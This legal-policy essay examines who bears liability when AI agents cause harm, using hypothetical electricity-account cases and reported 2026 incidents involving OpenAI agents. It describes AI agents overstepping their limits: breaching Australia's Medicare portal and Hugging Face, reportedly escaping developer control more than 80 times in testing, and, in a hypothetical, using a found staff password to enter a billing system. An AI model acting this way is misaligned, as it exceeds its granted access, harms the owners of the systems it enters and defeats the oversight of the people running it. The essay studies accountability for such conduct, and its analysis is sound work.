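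The breach of Australia's Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent in June 2026 could have tested that argument. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it in September and said there would "obviously be legal consequences". Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quoted the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who wanted a prosecution, and the lawyer Blaine Hattie, who called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind" because they can't hold intent or knowledge. It is also unclear how much of the data was restricted. Researchers used the portal to get aggregate health statistics, and OpenAI said the agent had accessed such statistics and internal file names, among other things.

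Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says that Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

The Australian government has focused on changing the law instead. On November 10 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and other agencies. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to create a new AI safety regulator, which could penalize companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't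 know the computer was dangerous.

Under Recommendation 8, officials would consider two criminal offenses. One would punish egregious breaches of the new regulations. The other would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Britain and Australia already have offenses of failing to prevent bribery, but these require somebody connected with the company to have paid or offered a bribe. The proposed AI offense would depend on what the model did, so it would remove the main obstacle in Case 4, which is that prosecutors have to find a human hacker.

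As described, the offense leaves large gaps. It covers the company that developed the model, but in the electricity example a different company may run the assistant and decide whether it can use passwords it finds. "Harmful conduct" could also include the canceled gas contract, which would make a misunderstood instruction a possible crime. Failing to take reasonable steps is closer to negligence than to recklessness. That standard is easier to accept for a company, which can't be imprisoned, than for an individual engineer. As of early December 2026, the government had not published a draft of the offense.

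A new offense could also discourage companies from reporting what their agents do. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach around August 11 and on September 10 emailed the agency that runs the portal. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It recommends considering mandatory reporting with time limits and exploring protections for companies that come forward, similar to existing Australian limits on how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyber incidents. If Parliament adopts those protections along with the new offense, it will have to decide whether prosecutors can use a company's report of an intrusion against that company.

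## Who bears the loss

Suppose that in Case 4, where the assistant uses a staff password to enter the billing system, the electricity supplier spends $60,000 finding out what the assistant saw and securing the system again. The supplier has already paid, so a court can only decide whether somebody else must repay it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) makes the same point about Hugging Face, that the company that gets hacked pays for the cleanup unless the law intervenes. According to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), there are few precedents on who else should pay or on how careful AI companies have to be.

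### The user

A customer who sends an agent to a site that forbids agents breaks the site's terms, if she agreed to them. The site's owner will usually just close her account. It could also sue her for breach of contract, but it would have to prove its losses, and a shop loses almost nothing when an agent buys one kettle. The supplier in Case 4 could show a $60,000 loss, but contract damages normally cover only losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract, and few people who open an electricity account expect their software to break into the billing system.

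The Ninth Circuit feared that a ruling against Perplexity would expose its customers to prosecution for conspiring with the company or aiding it. Under both theories, the customer must know what the provider is doing and intend to help. Most customers know nothing about a site's letters to a provider, though a customer who keeps using her agent after reading Amazon's message that it is unauthorized knows more. Prosecution still seems unlikely, given the Justice Department's policy on people who merely break a website's terms.

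The court's solution creates a different risk for her. If she is the one who accesses the site, its owner has a reason to act against her if it wants to keep agents out. If the supplier suspended her account and she had the assistant return using a neighbor's login, her position would be close to Nosal's.

A user is more likely to lose money through a bad purchase. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent someone's money without permission. Federal rules limit what a consumer loses through unauthorized transfers from her bank account, often to $50 if she reports them promptly. But the limit doesn't cover transfers by a person she gave her card or login to, until she tells the bank to stop that person's transfers. It is unclear whether an agent's provider counts as such a person. If it does,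 she bears the loss when her agent overspends.

A user can do little to prevent such a loss. She can choose a reputable provider, give clear instructions and read the assistant's questions before answering them, but she can't test how the assistant treats passwords it comes across.

### The provider and the developer

The provider of an AI assistant can test whether the assistant uses credentials its user did not supply, and can block it from doing so. The developer of the underlying model can train the model to leave such credentials alone, but may not know which products will use the model or what those products will connect to.

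A supplier that sues either company for negligence faces the rule against recovering purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied that rule to local businesses that lost customers when a gas storage site leaked and thousands of residents moved out. The businesses could not recover their lost income, even though the loss was foreseeable. The supplier could reply that the cost of securing its own system is more like the cost of repairing property than like income lost when customers leave. That reply is weaker if the assistant looked at some records but changed nothing.

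Under employer-style liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, they would have to decide whether the "employer" is the customer, who sets the task, or the provider, which determines how the agent carries it out. Courts have dealt with a similar problem when one company lends a worker to another, and they often ask who controlled the details of the work. Under that test, the employer would probably be the provider, much as a taxi passenger chooses the destination but isn't liable if the driver hits a cyclist.

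The usual reasons for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs also apply to providers, which profit from the assistant's work and can improve how it is done. But a program is not an employee, and the rule requires the employee to have committed a wrong. A court would therefore have to treat the assistant as an employee and judge its conduct as if it were a person's. Legislatures are better placed than courts to take both steps at once.

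Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, often without proof of carelessness. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act would settle that question. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) introduced it in September 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) compares AI systems to a defective toy car that injures a child.

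The comparison suggests a stricter standard than the bill's main design provision. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* makes a developer liable if the claimant proves, among other things, that the developer failed to use reasonable care in designing the product, a standard close to ordinary negligence. According to the bill's table of contents, the provision concerns harm to a "business or consumer", so the electricity supplier might be able to use it. Another section covers businesses that deploy AI systems. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

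The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless, and lets courts order them to disclose evidence. If an assistant contains a defective model, the model's developer can be liable alongside the assistant's provider.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, mainly injury, property damage and the loss of data they don't use for work. The supplier would recover nothing. The customer in Case 3, whose assistant cancels her gas, couldn't claim the cost of a worse contract either. If the cancellation left her house unheated in January and the pipes froze and burst, she could claim for the water damage.

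Paul Ohm told senators that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could also make AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Careless testing might be unfair, and a false claim that tests were secure could be deceptive.

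Some of the experts Johnson interviewed thought the FTC could also fine developers. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main method of recovering money for victims. The FTC could order a company to change how it tests agents, which might prevent another intrusion but wouldn't repay the supplier for this one.

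### The business that deploys an agent

Many agents work for businesses. Suppose an energy broker uses one to manage electricity accounts for small shops. The broker is the agent's user, but it has far more control than a household does. It decides which files and accounts the agent can access, and whether an employee reviews the agent's work. If an employee carelessly gives the agent access to everything, ordinary employer liability applies, because a person made the mistake.

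In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission.

The duty of care on such businesses is likely to grow. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that companies using agents will need reasonable protective measures as these incidents become foreseeable. The standards proposed in the Stop Rogue AI Act could help define those measures. Axios reported that the standards would cover evaluating an agent's security and reliability. Even if they remained voluntary, a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful business does.

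### The system owner

The supplier also made a mistake if one of its employees left the password in a shared document. Under California's general negligence rule, as described in an analysis by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, people are responsible for injuries their carelessness causes, except to the extent that the victim's own carelessness contributed. If the supplier had a valid negligence claim and a jury found it 30 percent at fault, it would recover $42,000 of its $60,000.

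How much owners should do to protect their systems is politically disputed. OpenAI and other technology companies published a letter urging organizations to make cyber defense an immediate priority. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, sees the letter as an attempt to make others pay for OpenAI's decisions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* similarly argues that computer users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

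A supplier needs to protect staff logins against ordinary thieves anyway, so it can't fairly charge that expense to AI companies. But it shouldn't have to pay for defenses it needs only because an AI laboratory can't contain its tests. That second cost is hard to estimate. PYMNTS reports that 57.1 percent of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue had incidents or losses involving "malicious bots and AI agents", but this figure doesn't separate agents that break in unasked from bots that criminals use.

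### Contract terms that move the loss

Providers can use their terms of service to pass losses to their users. They typically supply the product "as is" and cap their liability, often at what the user paid over the previous year. If the electricity customer pays $240 a year for her assistant and the canceled gas contract costs her $900, she can recover at most $240 under such a cap. An arbitration clause may also keep her claim out of court.

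A cap doesn't bind the supplier, which never agreed to it, but an indemnity clause can make the user cover what the provider owes the supplier. If the supplier won $60,000 from the provider, the provider could demand that sum from the user. Courts may refuse to enforce such a clause against a consumer as grossly unfair. They are less likely to protect the energy broker, although a large business may have enough bargaining power to make the provider indemnify it instead.

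In a summary of the AI AGENT Act, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) argues that an agent with access to a user's email and credit cards must act in a "fiduciary-like manner". A contract clause that makes the user pay for the agent's mistakes is hard to reconcile with that duty. The AI LEAD Act has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", and the EU directive prevents manufacturers from contracting out of the liability it creates.

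### California's ban on blaming the AI

In a California civil case, a company can't answer any of these claims by arguing that the agent autonomously caused the harm. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, bars that defense for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

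AB 316 leaves other defenses open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The provider in Case 4 can't avoid liability by arguing that its assistant chose to use the staff password. The provider can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that choice, though a jury may find this hard to distinguish from the forbidden argument. It can also point to the supplier's carelessness with the password or rely on a liability cap in its contract.

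AB 316 also doesn't create a new right to sue. The supplier still needs a claim that covers its $60,000 loss, and the law doesn't change the rule on purely financial losses. Because the law applies to anyone who "used" AI, the electricity customer can't blame her assistant's autonomy either. She has little need to, because asking for a cheaper tariff isn't careless.

### Suits and investigations after the 2026 incidents

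LASST's suit against OpenAI under California's computer-access statute is an early test of AB 316. LASST alleges that OpenAI gained unauthorized access, took data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from saying that its agents, not the company, did the hacking.

However, AB 316 may not help LASST prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the statute requires, because OpenAI can deny knowledge without blaming its agents' autonomy. LASST seems to have anticipated this. According to Lotz, it alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It also argues that OpenAI turned off the agents' safeguards and gave them tasks they couldn't solve as intended, but those facts are better evidence of carelessness than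 of knowledge.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 on theories that avoid much of this problem. One is that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were deceptive. Another, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), is that the company is a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the public.

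The California Attorney General argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it withheld details from state investigators. If the state has described the admission accurately, OpenAI would find it difficult to present the intrusion as a freak accident.

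California wants $2,500 for each violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total would be $200,000 if violations are counted by loss of control (80), $1.75 million if by agent (700), and $44 million if by recorded action (17,600). The money would be a public penalty and would not compensate Hugging Face.

Four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on November 12. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents beyond Hugging Face, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. In September, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

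These cases are more about stopping or punishing the companies' conduct than repaying victims. LASST and the four nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't let private plaintiffs recover damages. All the California suits are at an early stage, and there are no reports of a settlement. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI has alerted over 100 organizations to unauthorized activity by its models, so more claims could follow.

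The Trump administration has so far relied on existing law. Eastland reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing law would work better than new rules. On October 9, a new federal task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but it didn't specify the consequences of failing to do so. Existing law may give the supplier in Case 4 no claim.

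### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed amending the CFAA to fill that gap. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, confirmed on October 1 that they had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detailed account of its terms.

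According to that report, the bill would impose criminal and civil liability on two groups:

- Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- Developers would be liable if they failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.

The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general could bring cases against both.

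The rule for operators combines "knew" with "recklessly", which is puzzling. Before Hawley introduced the bill, Roll Call reported that he planned to make users liable for reckless deployment and AI firms liable for reckless design. If recklessness is enough, a company that kept its agents running after seeing them escape could be liable. If the company must know that its agent will hack, the rule adds much less to current law. Hawley has called OpenAI's test and its response to the incident "reckless", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, so he presumably wants recklessness to be enough.

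The developer's knowledge would rarely be in dispute, because any developer of a leading model knows that the model can hack. Liability would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That test is sensible for damages, and it would give the supplier in Case 4 the claim it lacks. But it is too harsh for criminal liability, especially since Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Recklessness would be a better threshold for criminal cases.

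The bill may also apply the wrong standard to providers. A company that builds a shopping assistant on another company's model might count as an operator, a developer or both. If it counts only as an operator, it would be liable for recklessness but not for ordinary carelessness, even though the company decides whether the assistant can use passwords it finds. Clearly defining the two roles would fix this.

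Opposition to the bill is partly about AI regulation in general. Roll Call reported that at the September hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stressed competition with China. Leonard Bailey's doubts about writing AI into the CFAA apply here too, since the bill would hold makers of AI agents to a standard that makers of other software don't face. But Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would go further than the bill.

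Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Nicholas Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The electricity supplier is such a third party because it has no contract with the developer. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

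### Who could have prevented a $60,000 loss most cheaply

Economists who study accidents often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Judge Learned Hand applied a related idea to negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. He wrote that an owner is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability).

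We can apply this to Case 4 with invented but plausible numbers. Suppose a provider's customers use 1,000 different suppliers. Its assistants carry out ten million tasks a year, and one task in a million ends with an assistant using a stray password to enter a supplier's system. At $60,000 each, the ten intrusions cost $600,000 a year.

| Party | Precaution | Cost per year | Share of intrusions prevented | Loss averted per year |
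|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Watch the assistant during every task, at $3 of their time | $30 million | 50% | $300,000 |
| Provider | Block credentials that the user did not supply | $200,000 | 90% | $540,000 |
| Developer | Train the model not to use passwords it comes across | $1 million | 60% | $360,000 |
| Suppliers | Add a second login check for staff, at $15,000 each | $15 million | 95% | $570,000 |

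Only the provider's precaution is worth its cost here. The suppliers' login check prevents slightly more intrusions, but each supplier would spend $15,000 to avoid an expected loss of $570. The check may still be worthwhile because it also stops human thieves. Asking users to watch every task is the worst option, since it costs 100 times what it saves and defeats the purpose of having an assistant.

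The result depends on the provider's size. A small provider with one million tasks a year would expect one intrusion. A $200,000 block would avert only $54,000 in losses, so under Hand's formula the provider wouldn't be careless to go without one. But if 100 such providers used the same model, their assistants would cause $6 million in losses a year. The model's developer could avert $3.6 million of that by spending $1 million on training, while separate blocks would cost the providers $20 million. The developer should therefore bear more of the loss when it supplies many small providers, and the provider should bear more when it is large enough to build its own controls.

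The answer also changes with who set the agent's permissions.

| Who set the permissions | What they did | Cost of doing it properly | Loss averted | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Let the assistant use any password by default | $200,000 a year | $540,000 a year | Provider |
| Energy broker | Turned off the provider's block and opened all its files to the agent, causing five intrusions a year | $10,000 a year | $270,000 a year | Broker |
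| User | Turned off the block after a clear warning, raising the risk to one in 10,000 | $1 of inconvenience per task | $5.40 per task | User in theory, but see below |
| Supplier | Gave customers' agents a token that also opened the billing system, causing one investigation a year | $500 | Nearly $60,000 a year | Supplier |

In the last row, the supplier may not even have an access claim, because its own token let the agent in.

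The arithmetic in the user's row isn't enough to decide who should pay. She was careless, but few households can pay $60,000, so making her liable wouldn't help the supplier much. The provider also chose to offer the switch. If one task in a hundred ran with the block off, those tasks alone would cause ten intrusions a year, as many as if the provider had never built the block. Unless users have a good reason to need the switch, the provider should remove it or pay for the resulting losses.

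The argument for moving liability away from the provider is stronger in the broker's case, because the broker knew what was in its files, had staff who could restrict the agent, and could buy insurance. The provider should still share the loss if it hid the relevant setting or made the unsafe option the default.

The Hugging Face intrusion is simpler because OpenAI was the user, provider and developer, so no customer or outside company could have stopped the agents. The only other party that might have prevented the intrusion more easily was Hugging Face, through its own security, but its users, not the company, had apparently exposed the credentials.
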